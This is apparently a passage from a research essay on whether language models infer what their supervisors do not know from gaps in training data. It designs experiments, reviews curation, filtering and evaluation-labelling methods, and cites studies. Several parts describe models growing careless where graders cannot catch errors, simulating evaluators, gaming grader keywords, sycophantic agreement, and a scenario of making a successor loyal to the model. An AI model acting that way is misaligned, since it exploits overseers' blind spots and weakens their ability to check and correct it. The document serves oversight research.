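The learners in the earlier calculations compare explanations of a gap by how likely each makes the gap. Gradient training, which adjusts a model's parameters step by step to reduce its loss, does not require this comparison. A model that attributes the missing customs answers to ignorance and one that attributes them to cost both predict that the next answer will not be about customs duties, so they have the same loss. Only the model's existing associations, or other data about the team, can favour one explanation.

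A model is more likely to learn an explanation that helps it predict something else. Knowing that City 50337 is Paris helps to predict thousands of distances. Knowing that the team does not understand customs duties might help to predict that its answers on import licences are vague, that it forwards foreign parcels to another department, or that its grades on customs answers are erratic. With enough clues of this kind, ordinary training could favour the right explanation. This is much less likely with a clean dataset, in which the gap is the only clue.

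The experiments that do show out-of-context reasoning may also involve less reasoning than the name suggests. Wang, Engels and colleagues repeated several of them on Gemma 3 12B, a mid-sized Google model. They found that fine-tuning often did little more than add one fixed vector to the model's internal activations, which pushed it towards a concept it already had, such as risk. Training such a vector directly had a similar effect. They also trained a model to take risks only when a trigger was present, and it learned to do this but could not report the condition. A fact such as "this team understands refunds but not customs duties" is also conditional, and a general push towards "ignorance" would not capture it.

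Models can also learn links that have no basis. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, taught five models facts about made-up people. For example, everyone who lived in a certain city spoke its language, or everyone who played a certain sport liked the same kind of music. The models saw both facts for a fifth of the people. For the rest, they saw only the first and had to fill in the second. They did this almost perfectly for cities and languages, where the link is real, but they also learned most of the arbitrary links. Guessing among the five answers of the right kind would give the expected answer an average rank of 2, where 0 is the top. The models did better than that in 17 of the 20 pairings of a model with a false link, sometimes after only four people per pair of facts.

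A model might associate gaps in its training examples with ignorance because the two often occur together in its data, and infer ignorance even where a gap has another cause. This would be enough to change its behaviour towards the team that trains it. The model would also infer ignorance in knowledgeable teams as readily as in ignorant ones.

Sometimes the expected inference does not appear. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a model to like sports teams from coastal US states and another to like teams from the South, with just under 100 examples each. He expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both models' political answers differed from the original model's, but they changed in similar ways and without a clear lean in either direction. If he had trained only the southern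 model, he could have mistaken some of these changes for a political inference. For the same reason, an experiment on gaps needs to compare fine-tuned models with each other.

### A test with matched datasets

A direct test could give models the same gap but different explanations for it. Shafto and colleagues did this with people by changing only the stated origin of the widgets. Suppose a made-up company has 8,000 answered customer questions, 400 on each of 20 subjects. One dataset leaves out all 400 answers about one subject, such as customs duties. The other leaves out 400 answers picked at random from all the subjects, so both contain 7,600 answers.

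Before training on either dataset, the models read documents about the company and its support team. The documents explain that the team leaves out one subject, but do not name the subject. There are four versions of the documents.

| Account in the documents | Why the team leaves a subject out | What a careful reader should conclude if it is customs duties |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | The team does not understand it | The team does not know customs duties |
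| Cost | The team understands it, but the answers take too long to check | The team knows customs duties |
| Chance | The team understands every subject, and a lottery removed one | The team knows customs duties |
| None | The documents do not explain it | It depends on what the reader assumes about such teams |

The documents have to leave the subject unnamed for this to test inference. If they stated that the team does not understand customs duties, a model could repeat this without learning anything from the gap. They also should not list all the company's subjects, because a model trained on the dataset with random deletions could then detect that none is missing. The lottery has to remove a whole subject, because 7,600 independent draws would practically never miss one that makes up 5% of the questions.

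A fifth version does name the subject and state that the team does not understand it. This version shows how much a model's behaviour changes when the model doesn't have to infer anything. If it has no effect, we can conclude little about inference from the other results.

Several details affect whether the test can work.

- All models should also read the same texts about customs duties, and should answer at least 90% of test questions on them correctly before they see the team's answers. The rules can be those of an invented country, so that no model has an advantage from earlier training.
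- Training should cover the customers' questions as well as the answers. Otherwise the model has little reason to learn which subjects come up.
- The documents should contain no examples of a model behaving differently towards an ignorant team, because the model could simply copy them.
- Nobody should leave stray customs answers in the dataset with the gap. In the experiment with the ships, 2% of the examples were enough to overturn the effect of the documents.
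- The model should not be too small. Baines and colleagues found that documents had no effect on the behaviour of a model with 4 billion parameters at any amount they tried.

### What to measure

The experimenters should first ask the models about the team, for example which subject it does not understand and how likely it is to spot a mistake in a customs answer. Asking the same questions about subjects the team covers, and about another company's team, would show whether the answers are specific to the gap. Asking the model directly may not be the best method. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a model with an added "observer" role, trained to answer questions about the model's own behaviour. The observer scored 0.907 at detecting problems such as flattery and cheating, compared with 0.776 for asking the model itself, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and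 1 is perfect. The experimenters would need to train an observer for this test on questions about other teams, so that it does not learn the expected answer.

The second measure is accuracy on customs questions. The prompt should state whether the support team or a customs officer will grade the answer. The third set of measures assesses care and honesty on the same questions by counting how often the model invents a regulation number, leaves out an exception it knows, agrees with a team member's false statement, or says "I don't know" when it can answer.

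Comparing the two graders helps to separate three effects that would otherwise look alike.

| What the model has learned | Customs answers that the team will grade | Customs answers that an officer will grade |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the team, but it has had less practice | Worse after the gap, to the same extent under every account | Equally worse |
| To write like a team that does not know customs duties | Worse after the gap, mainly under the ignorance account | Equally worse |
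| That the team cannot check these answers | Less careful after the gap, mainly under the ignorance account | No worse |

Only the last row would show a model using its supervisor's ignorance, like the evaluation simulators that Friedl and colleagues describe. Supervised training on finished answers does little to reward the model for adapting to its grader, so a second round should use reinforcement learning with graders who actually miss customs mistakes. The documents' effect may shrink in that round. In one of Baines and colleagues' models, documents about the charter raised charter-following by 34% after supervised training but by only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

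### Comparisons, seeds and negative results

The main comparison subtracts the effect of lost practice. With A for accuracy on customs questions that the team will grade, it is

effect = (A_ignorance, gap − A_ignorance, random) − (A_cost, gap − A_cost, random)

Suppose accuracy is 90% under both accounts when examples are deleted at random. When the data has the gap instead, accuracy is 82% under the ignorance account and 87% under the cost account. Lost practice then explains a drop of 3 points, and the ignorance account adds another 5. The experimenters should repeat the calculation using the chance account instead of the cost account, and using each measure of care and honesty instead of accuracy. The version with no account of the gap shows what models assume by default, which matters most for real datasets because they rarely come with one.

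Each combination of an account and a dataset needs about 20 runs, and every run should have a new random seed, new names for the company and its staff, and freshly worded documents. Each of four subjects should be the missing one in five of the 20 runs. Four accounts and two datasets require 160 runs, plus 20 for the version that states the team's ignorance outright.

Five runs would be too few to detect an effect of 5 points or rule one out. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the main comparison, which combines four accuracies, has a standard deviation of 3 × √4 = 6 points. The 95% confidence interval then extends about 2.8 points to either side of the estimate with 20 runs, but 7.4 points with five.

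The experimenters should decide before training what would count as a negative result. They might treat 5 points as the smallest effect that matters. A negative result would then require the intervals for the comparisons with cost and with chance to lie entirely between −5 and 5, so a wide interval that includes zero would not be enough. If there is no effect, 20 runs give each comparison about a 90% chance of meeting this standard. A negative result would also require that the models know the missing subject, can name it as the one the team leaves out, and change by more than 5 points when the documents state the team's ignorance outright.

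Failures at earlier points would mean different things. If the models cannot name the missing subject, they have not learned what the data cover, or cannot report it, and the test cannot show how they would explain a gap. If they name it but judge the team equally knowledgeable under all the accounts, they have not linked the gap to ignorance. If they make that link but answer as carefully as before, they have inferred the team's limits but do not act on them, at least in this setting. And if they judge the team just as likely to be ignorant when cost or chance explains the gap, they have learned to associate gaps with ignorance regardless of cause.

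## Curating a dataset so that its gaps reveal less

A team that has to release a model before anyone runs such a test can still *curate* its dataset, which means choosing, removing, adding or reweighting examples before training. Curation can make a gap less informative in several ways.

| Method | Main cost | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the gap with labels from better experts | Expert time | A second expert rejects many of the new labels, or the new examples are easy to tell from the old ones |
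| Fill it with later outcomes | Waiting | Some kinds of case in the gap never produce an outcome |
| Fill it with the same supervisor's guesses | Wrong labels | Labels in this region contradict each other more often than elsewhere |
| Cut other gaps as decoys | Good examples | Outsiders who know the subject but not the team still pick the real gap more often than chance |
| Remove names, confidence scores and documents about the supervisors | Information for weighting labels | A simple program can still sort the examples by author, or the trained model still names the supervisors' weak subjects |

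### Filling the gap

The supervisor who labelled 180 of 200 numbers left out the 20 closest to the cut-off of 0.5. An expert who can reliably label those 20 would close the gap and reduce the learner's largest possible error from 0.0525 to 0.0025. By halving the remaining range each time, the expert can find the cut-off with at most five labels, and the others follow from the rule. Customs duties have no such structure. Knowing the duty on shoes helps little in predicting the duty on cheese, so a team would have to pay for many more answers.

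If the team can wait, it may learn the right answers from later outcomes, such as the duty a customer ended up paying in a customs case. This needs less expertise, but it covers only parcels that somebody sent. If customers cancelled their orders after hearing about a high duty, there is no outcome to record, so the most expensive cases may stay missing.

Correct labels teach the model about customs, but if the same team keeps grading its answers, they still can't spot mistakes. A model that infers this will be right, so the expert also has to help with the grading.

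The easiest way to fill the gap is with the supervisor's own guesses. If they are right 70% of the time, the 20 new labels contain about six errors, and how much these reveal depends on where they fall. If the errors are independent, there is only about a 0.2% chance that all 20 labels fit a single cut-off, so the band will almost certainly contain contradictions, such as a positive label for 0.4725 and a negative one for 0.4925. The other 180 labels contain none. A learner can average out some of these errors, but it can also tell from the contradictions where the supervisor was guessing.

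A supervisor who believes that the cut-off is 0.53 also gets 70% of the band right, because only the six numbers between 0.5 and 0.53 receive the wrong label. The labels are consistent with each other, so a learner with no other information sees no gap or contradiction and learns the wrong cut-off. A learner that knows the true cut-off from another source can see exactly where the supervisor is mistaken. Guesses therefore hide the supervisor's ignorance only if they are consistent and the learner does not know better, and in that case the learner adopts the mistake.

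Filling the gaps with invented text has not worked well either. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They then added documents that another model had rewritten to contain false claims about the subject, hoping to make the real facts harder to learn. Training on these documents often raised the models' scores on questions about the real facts. The researchers suspect that even false text on the subject was enough to help the models guess test answers.

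### Cutting decoy gaps

A team that can't fill a gap in its dataset could create decoy gaps so that the real one doesn't stand out. In the threshold case, four decoys of the same width would remove another 80 numbers and leave 100. If the learner knows that exactly one of the five gaps comes from the supervisor's ignorance, and all five look equally likely, it has a one in five chance of picking the real one.

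The real gap stands out from the four decoys because the numbers on either side of it have opposite labels, whereas the numbers on either side of each decoy have the same label. A learner who knows that cases near a boundary are the hardest will pick the real gap. Even a rough idea of which cases are hard removes most of the decoys' protection. If the learner thinks the supervisor is 16 times as likely to be unsure about the real gap as about any one decoy, it gives the real gap a probability of 16/(16 + 4) = 80%.

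A support team would face the same problem if it removed examples about refunds as a decoy, since nobody would believe that a support team does not understand refunds. Import licences or product safety law would be more believable gaps, but good answers on difficult subjects are the hardest to replace. The 80 numbers deleted in the threshold case were redundant, but in most datasets the deleted examples would have taught the model something.

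The figure of one in five also assumes that the learner suspects decoys. In the earlier calculation, a gap lowered an auditor's belief that the supervisor could label the missing numbers from 80% to 17%. An auditor who does not suspect decoys and repeats this calculation for each of the five gaps will conclude that the supervisor probably does not understand any of those regions. The decoys then fail to hide the supervisor's real ignorance and make the supervisor look ignorant in four regions that the supervisor understands.

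The team can't avoid this drawback by keeping the decoy examples at a low weight. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal reduced how much small chess models learned about one kind of position. Giving every example of it a tenth of the normal weight had the same effect on the models' skill as keeping a tenth of the examples at full weight.

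### Removing names, scores and descriptions

Suppose the support team's spreadsheet records who wrote each answer and how sure they were. Low confidence scores beside the customs answers would directly reveal to a model what the team does not know. The team can easily delete the scores and names before training, but the answers still contain information about their authors.

In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested how well a program could tell four annotators apart. The annotators had judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and had explained each judgement. The program learned from their annotations of 250 sentence pairs, then had to identify who had annotated 250 new pairs. It named the right person 57% of the time from a single annotation, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96% of the time from the average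 of 50 annotations by the same person.

The program had two advantages over a model trained on anonymous answers. It learned from annotations with names attached, and the researchers had already grouped the test annotations by author. A dataset can supply such groups by accident if each person's answers are next to each other in the file, so the team should at least shuffle the answers.

Paraphrasing can hide a writer's style, but it can also remove content. *I Am No One* (2026) gives the example of a blog post that discusses an article, continues an earlier thread and asks for advice on the blog's design. One privacy method hid the author but reduced the post to a single sentence. Another shortened it about as much without hiding the author. The paper's proposed method hid the author and kept the post's structure. A careless paraphrase of a customs answer could easily drop an exception that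 the customer needs to know about, so someone should compare a sample of the paraphrases with the originals.

Names and scores are also useful to the team. REALM and the Dawid–Skene procedure require a record of who wrote each label, and auditors need the log of skipped questions. The team can keep all of this in a separate file that the model never trains on.

Documents about the supervisors are harder to remove, because they may be spread throughout a model's training data. The closest evidence on removing them concerns text about AI systems. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and asked them to choose between an acceptable and a misaligned action in various scenarios. In one scenario, the model could make its successor loyal to it instead of to the developers.

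| Training data | Misaligned choices, scenarios like those in the added documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary web text plus documents about AI systems that behave well | 9% | 6% |

The filter flagged about 9% of all documents in the main training stage, yet filtering had a smaller effect than adding documents, which made up about 1% of the training data. These effects shrank but did not disappear after the models were further trained to be helpful and safe.

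The benefit may not extend to more realistic tasks. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a follow-up in which a model about the size of o4-mini was trained on some of the same documents. In tests where the models acted as agents, those trained on the documents were indistinguishable from the baseline. In situations unlike the documents, further reinforcement learning influenced the models' behaviour more than the documents did.

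A model can also learn about its graders without reading any description of them. OpenAI has published reasoning in which a model speculates that its training environment may check answers for certain keywords. A model that reasons this way about its graders might infer from a few wrongly marked answers that they are weak on customs duties.

### Training only on easy examples

Some researchers propose training models only on questions that people can answer reliably, hoping the models will apply what they learn to harder ones. The supervisor who dropped the 20 uncertain numbers did this. All 180 remaining labels are correct, but the examples cover only what the supervisor knows, so a learner can infer the limits of that knowledge.

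Training on an easy-only set could also produce either of two kinds of model. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) describes them with terms from a 2021 report by Christiano and colleagues. A *direct translator* faithfully reports what the model internally represents. A *human simulator*, which is similar to Friedl and colleagues' evaluation simulator, reports what a human judge would infer from limited evidence. The two might disagree about 0.5025, but not about any of the 180 easy numbers.

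Transfer from easy to hard questions is also unreliable. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used the results of thousands of language models to rate the difficulty of every question in six test collections. They divided each collection into ten difficulty levels, trained models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on one level at a time, and tested them on the other nine. Models improved mainly on levels close to the one they had trained on. On distant levels, they sometimes did worse than before training.

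Other training methods seem to transfer better than the supervised fine-tuning that Kordi and colleagues used. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that training on easy planning problems improved results on hard ones with every method tested except plain supervised fine-tuning. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied *on-policy distillation*, in which a teacher model gives a student model feedback on the student's own answers. Training on very easy maths problems and training on very hard ones both helped, with final scores less than two points apart. But students trained on either extreme generally did worse than those trained on a more diverse mixture.

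Kordi and colleagues also found that people and models have trouble with different questions. Human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, mostly had little or no correlation with difficulty for models. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 in one collection of maths problems and at −0.08 in another. A set of questions that people consider easy will therefore leave out some that are easy for the model. The model's own weakness can't account for these omissions, so they are better evidence of what people find hard.

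In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (February 2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues argue that earlier tests of training on easy examples alone used unusually convenient datasets. In these, no other feature stands out to the model more than truth, right and wrong answers are equally common, and the model can answer every question. They tested methods on datasets that each lack one of these properties. Their easy-to-hard method trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activations, using labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, and applied it to harder tasks such as school maths. They also tested methods that use no labels, and mixtures of the two approaches.

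| How the dataset was less convenient | Result |
|---|---|
| The prompt mentions that a character agrees with one of two solutions, chosen at random | Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy |
| One of the two solutions has extra punctuation | Most methods stayed within 5 points |
| At least 99% of the training examples are harmless computer commands, and the task is to recognise malicious ones | The easy-to-hard method scored 0.87 with a larger model and 0.67 with a smaller one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect), and no other method scored above 0.75 |
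| The dataset mixes maths problems with political opinions | All methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the maths |

The shortage of malicious commands did not affect the easy-to-hard method, which never trained on them. No method did reliably well on any of the three problems, and combining approaches only partly helped. The first row matters most for supervision, because a method meant to find the true answer was partly finding the answer that somebody agrees with, as a human simulator would. Canavan and colleagues used two Llama models from 2024, which did not write out their reasoning, and did not test any method that fine-tunes the whole model. They concede that some of their datasets are unrealistic, especially the one that mixes maths and politics.

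### What models recover after filtering

Developers sometimes filter training data to keep models from learning something dangerous. Studies of such filters show how much of a removed subject a model can reconstruct from the remaining data.

In chess, a player whose king is under attack is in *check* and must deal with the attack at once. Marosi and Antal trained models on games in which no check ever occurs, then tested them on the first check in new games. Among the legal replies, these models ranked the player's actual move first in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models trained on ordinary games. The models trained without checks were worse at distinguishing legal replies from illegal ones. This was tested with pairs of positions and two moves, where one move was legal only in the first position and the other only in the second. The smallest model trained without checks ranked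 the legal move higher in both positions for 65% of pairs, and the largest did so for 78%, compared with 93–97% for models trained on ordinary games.

Other models were trained on chess games that included checks, but never to predict the replies. When the researchers restored this part of the training, the models reached the target level with less than 1% of the data that a new model needed, or 3–7.5% counting a warm-up period without the restored examples. A made-up rule of equal difficulty took 2.4 to 16 times as much data as the real one, so the models must have been using what they already knew about chess. The result was similar for the programming language Rust. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 3% of the usual amount of Rust text, predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. Once the full data returned, the filtered model closed half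 of this difference with 2.1% of the data that the unfiltered model needed to reach the same accuracy.

A filter works better if it also removes related material. When the chess models were not trained on positions that were similar to check positions but had no check, they learned an estimated 63% less about check from the rest of their data. Leaving out training on random positions instead reduced this learning by 19% or 33%. To keep a model from working out customs rules, a team might therefore also have to remove material on import licences and shipping rules.

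Filtering can still slow learning greatly. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed individual *tokens*, the words and parts of words that a model reads, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent was about one 30th of the computing power. A filter that labelled medical text even slightly less accurately was much less effective.

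The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data learned little about the removed subject even after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about it. Several hundred steps or fewer are usually enough to undo other safeguards. The 300 million tokens were only about 0.05% as much as the models' original training data, so this finding is consistent with the results for Rust, where the model trained on much more. The filtered models also answered well when the prompt included the relevant passage.

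A filtered model may also be able to identify which subject is missing from its training data. Rathi and Radford trained a simple classifier to distinguish medical tokens from others using a model's internal activations. It worked almost as well on filtered models as on unfiltered ones, and the difference shrank as models grew. They then trained models to refuse medical questions. The model whose medical tokens they had replaced with a placeholder refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that the models learn to separate what they were trained on from what they were not. The researchers supplied labelled examples in both tests, so neither shows that a model identifies a gap without them. But the models learned to recognise the gap easily, so filtering had not hidden it well.

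These filtering studies all measure skills and knowledge rather than a model's beliefs about its supervisors, which may be harder to filter out. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) argues that models can generalise to unsafe behaviour from completely safe data. Similarly, a model could infer from job adverts, complaints and forum posts that support teams rarely understand customs law, though none of these documents mention the team that trains it.

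### Closing a gap or hiding it

Expert labels and decoys can both keep a model from inferring what its supervisors do not know, but only expert labels make the model better at the missing subject. Suppose customers ask 100 questions about customs duties and 100 about each of four other difficult subjects. A model gets 5 in 100 wrong on a subject it has trained on and 10 in 100 wrong on one it has not. It makes another 10 careless errors per 100 questions on any subject where it infers that nobody can check its answers. With decoys, there are gaps in all five subjects, and the model picks one at random and makes the careless errors there.

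| What the team does | Wrong customs answers | Wrong answers on the other four subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the gap as it is | 20 | 20 |
| Cuts the other four subjects as decoys | 12 | 48 |
| Has experts fill the gap and help with grading | 5 | 20 |

The decoys mostly shift the model's carelessness to subjects the team can check, without making the model more careful. It makes 28 more mistakes on those subjects. This could be worthwhile if one undetected customs error does far more harm than several errors the team can correct. Expert labels are better on both counts, if the team can get them.

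Some gaps in a dataset can't be filled. Researchers who want to train models on problems that no person can solve have no expert to ask, and the outcomes that would show which answers were right may take years to arrive. Hiding the gap could then keep a model from inferring where its mistakes will go unnoticed, so it might take more care everywhere. Some measures also take so little effort that they need little justification. Deleting confidence scores and shuffling the answers takes minutes and removes no answers, and deleting names also protects the annotators' privacy.

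The main objection to hiding gaps in the supervisors' knowledge is that the gaps remain, so hiding them protects the supervisors only until the model learns about them some other way. It could learn about them from a document in its prompt, a few wrongly graded answers or general knowledge about what people find difficult. More capable models are probably better at using all of these sources, so hiding the gaps is likely to work worst on the models that are hardest to supervise.

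Hiding gaps can also mislead people. Auditors and the team's own successors will find it harder to see where the labels are weak if the dataset has the supervisor's guesses filled in, or contains four decoys. A private record of every change solves this only if everyone who relies on the dataset can read it. Concealment also conflicts with telling the model how reliable its supervisors are, because a model that discovers decoys has reason to doubt what the team says about itself.

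The team may not find out whether hiding the gap has worked. It can check expert labels by asking a second expert, but a model that has inferred what its supervisors do not know may give the same answers as one that has not, except on questions those supervisors cannot grade. To detect the difference, the team needs some customs questions with reliable answers, and it could also have used those to start filling the gap.

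## Telling the model how reliable its supervisor is

A team can tell the model what its supervisors do not know instead of hiding it. The team adds to every training example a description of how the answer was produced or graded, and after training it asks the model for answers that would suit a better supervisor. Harris and colleagues proposed a method of this kind, *evaluation-conditioned training*, in August 2026.

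### How evaluation labels work

The support team would go through these steps.

1. It writes an *evaluation label* for each kind of feedback it gives, such as "graded by support staff with no customs training" or "graded by support staff who looked up the official tariff".
2. It puts the matching label in the prompt of every training example, so that the label and the quality of the feedback vary together.
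3. It trains the model in the usual way, either on finished answers or by reinforcement learning.
4. When customers use the model, the prompt contains a label that never appeared in training, such as "graded by a customs lawyer with unlimited time".

The model should learn to give the answer that the described evaluator would prefer, and then do the same for an evaluator better than any the team has. This works only if the team is better at describing its feedback accurately than at giving accurate feedback, and if the model has already learned enough to infer what a better evaluator would prefer.

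A label can also reduce how much training has to change the model. *Inoculation prompting*, a related method, uses the same idea. Developers explicitly request the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt and later drop the request. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes the effect as "explaining away". Suppose a mistaken grader accepts "no duty" for 90% of gifts, and the model gives this answer 10% of the time with an ordinary prompt. To match the grader, training has to make the answer nine times as likely. If a label describing the grader raises the model's rate to 60%, training has to make the answer only 1.5 times as likely, so the model should be less likely to repeat the mistake when the label is gone.

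Inoculation prompting requires developers to know the unwanted behaviour in advance. *Teaching Models to Dream of Better Monitors through Evaluation Conditioned Training*, an online post about an earlier version of the newer method, argues that an evaluation label needs to describe only the criteria the team uses.

### Political writing and simple sums

Harris and colleagues tried the method in two small experiments. For the first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 3,240 pairs of political prompts, each with a progressive and a conservative position on the same issue. It wrote from one of four political perspectives, arguing well for positions that suited the perspective and badly for the others. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on these answers, with labels that described the perspective. They then tested it on 1,350 new pairs with a label it had never seen, which described an unbiased evaluator.

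In the second experiment, a user gave an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and Qwen2.5-7B had to say whether it was correct. When the user was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for saying so and a reward s between 0.5 and 1.5 for agreeing. The label gave s as a "suggestibility level" from 33% to 100%. In the test, the label was 0%.

| | Even-handed answers, politics | Refusals, politics | False agreement, sums | Accuracy, sums |
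|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82.0% | 8.7% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Trained without labels | 49.8% | 3.8% | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 49.4% | 3.5% | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Trained with correct labels | 64.8% | 0.5% | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The models in the third row saw the same kinds of label as those in the fourth, but in random order, so the labels were unrelated to the feedback. If the word "unbiased" in the test prompt were enough to improve the answers, these models should have improved too. They did not, so the improvement must come from having learned what the labels mean. But a model trained on shuffled labels learns to ignore them, so this control does not show whether the model trained without labels would have improved if somebody had asked it to be unbiased.

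The political model was still much less even-handed than before training. The biased answers reduced its even-handedness by 32 percentage points, and the labels restored 15. Harris and colleagues point out that the original model had never seen the biased data, which represent a situation where a team has no better data. But the experiment shows that labels can limit the damage from bad data, not that they can make a model behave better than it did at the start. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, came from the same family as the model that wrote the training answers, which may have affected the scores.

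In the arithmetic test, false agreement and accuracy add up to about 100%, so the table apparently gives false agreement as a share of all answers. Half of the users' sums were right, so 47.9% means the model agreed with nearly every wrong one. Training without labels could hardly change this behavior, because s averages 1 and agreeing with a wrong answer earned as much on average as correcting it. With labels, the model learned to correct users when the label was strict in six of nine runs, and kept agreeing in the other three.

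This test was also easier than it looks. Whenever s was below 1, correcting the user earned more reward, so about half of the training examples already rewarded honesty. At 0%, the model only had to keep doing what had been rewarded between 33% and 67%. The online post concedes that such a task is poorly suited to showing an advantage over training on the best-supervised examples alone. It also reports that the result depended heavily on details such as putting the label in bold. Harris and colleagues used a test at a held-out label of 17% to monitor training and choose which version of each model to keep, which a team without reliable answers could not do.

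### When the prompt states a reliability

Evaluation labels work only if models give descriptions the right weight. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) measures whether they do this for descriptions in a prompt. The model sees a few numbers scattered around a hidden mean, with a standard deviation of 60, and predicts the next one. The prompt may also include a description of where the hidden mean came from, such as a normal distribution with mean 510 and standard deviation 10.

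An ideal reader would give this description the same weight as 60²/10² = 36 numbers. If the two numbers shown are 548 and 431, which average 489.5, the best prediction is (36 × 510 + 2 × 489.5)/38, or about 509. A description's value is measured by how many extra numbers would reduce the error as much. For the ideal reader, descriptions this precise were worth 34.6 numbers. Without reasoning, none of the six models got even a third of that value, but with reasoning, four predicted almost as well as the ideal reader.

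They then warned three models that the description had a 10% or 50% chance of being wrong, in which case the mean could be any whole number from 100 to 999. The descriptions were wrong at the stated rates.

| | Value when 10% are wrong | Value when 50% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal reader | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| Reader whose trust stays fixed at the stated rate | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning | 4.8 | 0.8 |
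| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, with reasoning | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Sol, without reasoning | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without reasoning | 1.0 | 0.0 |

A negative value means the description made predictions worse. Most of the ideal reader's advantage comes from checking the description against the numbers. If the description gives a mean of 510 and the numbers are all near 800, the description is probably wrong. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol and Opus made this check almost perfectly.

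GPT-6 Sol and Opus usually came close to the ideal reader's answers only when the prompt specified what to expect if the description was wrong. When the prompt gave a 50% chance of error and described the mean in that case only as "unknown", 10% of GPT-6 Sol's answers and 15% of Opus's were close. When it specified what the mean would be instead, the shares rose to 90% and 98%. A label such as "this grader is right half the time" may therefore work better if the team adds what the grader tends to get wrong, for example that it treats all gifts as exempt.

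Nguyen and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on descriptions that did not state their reliability. Networks trained on descriptions that were right 90% of the time still gave them a weight of about 0.88 when every description was right, and gained only 60% of the possible benefit. This supports labelling feedback with its reliability, since without labels a model has no sign that a new supervisor is better than the old one. But the researchers did not test labels in training, and their prompts gave the reliability as an exact number, which real teams rarely know.

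### Interpreting feedback through the evaluator's beliefs

Developers can also use what they know about an evaluator without telling the model. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose working out what the evaluator believed the model had done and applying the feedback to that behavior. They cite an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes only hovered in front of the ball, and evaluators who saw a video from one angle approved because they thought the hand had grasped it. Ordinary training then rewards hovering, but developers who know what the evaluators believed can reward grasping instead.

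The proposal describes behaviour by its *features*, such as whether a program works or has a security hole. The developers want to find the value of each feature to the evaluator.

score given = Σ (believed strength of feature × value of feature)

true value = Σ (actual strength of feature × value of feature)

Suppose an evaluator gives 3 points to a working program without noticing its security hole. Developers who know this can conclude that working code is worth 3, but they can't tell from the score how the evaluator feels about security holes. If the evaluator then spots a hole in a second working program and gives it −2, the developers can infer that a hole is worth −5 and correct the first program's score from 3 to −2.

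Lang and Forré call whatever the feedback leaves open the *ambiguity*. It disappears exactly when any two sets of values that would produce the same feedback also agree on every possible behaviour. If the developers know nothing about the values beforehand, the actual features of each possible behaviour must equal a weighted sum of the features that the evaluator believed were present in the examples:

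λ(ξ) = Σ Z(ξ, o) ε(o)

Here λ(ξ) lists the actual features of behaviour ξ, ε(o) lists the believed features of example o, and the Z are any fixed weights. The evaluator must therefore recognise each kind of problem at least some of the time. Background knowledge can replace some examples. In a case with four features of children's stories, four stories are enough to learn what a child likes, and three are enough if the developers know that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree.

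All this assumes that the developers know both the actual features and the believed ones. Lang and Forré prove that a more general model of the evaluator is enough, as long as it can express everything the true one can and still leaves no ambiguity. In practice, they suggest using a capable model's internal activations as the actual features. The believed features would come from a version of the model that shares the evaluator's blind spots, perhaps an earlier training checkpoint or the same model prompted to think like a typical human evaluator. Developers would train a simple scoring rule on the weaker version to predict human feedback, then apply it to the stronger version. Lang and Forré report no experiments on this proposal, and they call the step that imitates the evaluator's beliefs the most speculative part.

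### Supervisors who do not know their blind spots

A team cannot disclose a weakness it is unaware of. Harris and colleagues reply that describing how one gives feedback is still easier than giving feedback that reflects what one wants, and that the method only has to improve training, not perfect it. The reply is convincing for plain facts about procedure. For example, a support team that doesn't know its customs answers are wrong can still report that nobody on the team has studied customs law. Estimating reliability from the labels can supplement these disclosures, but not where all the supervisors make the same mistake.

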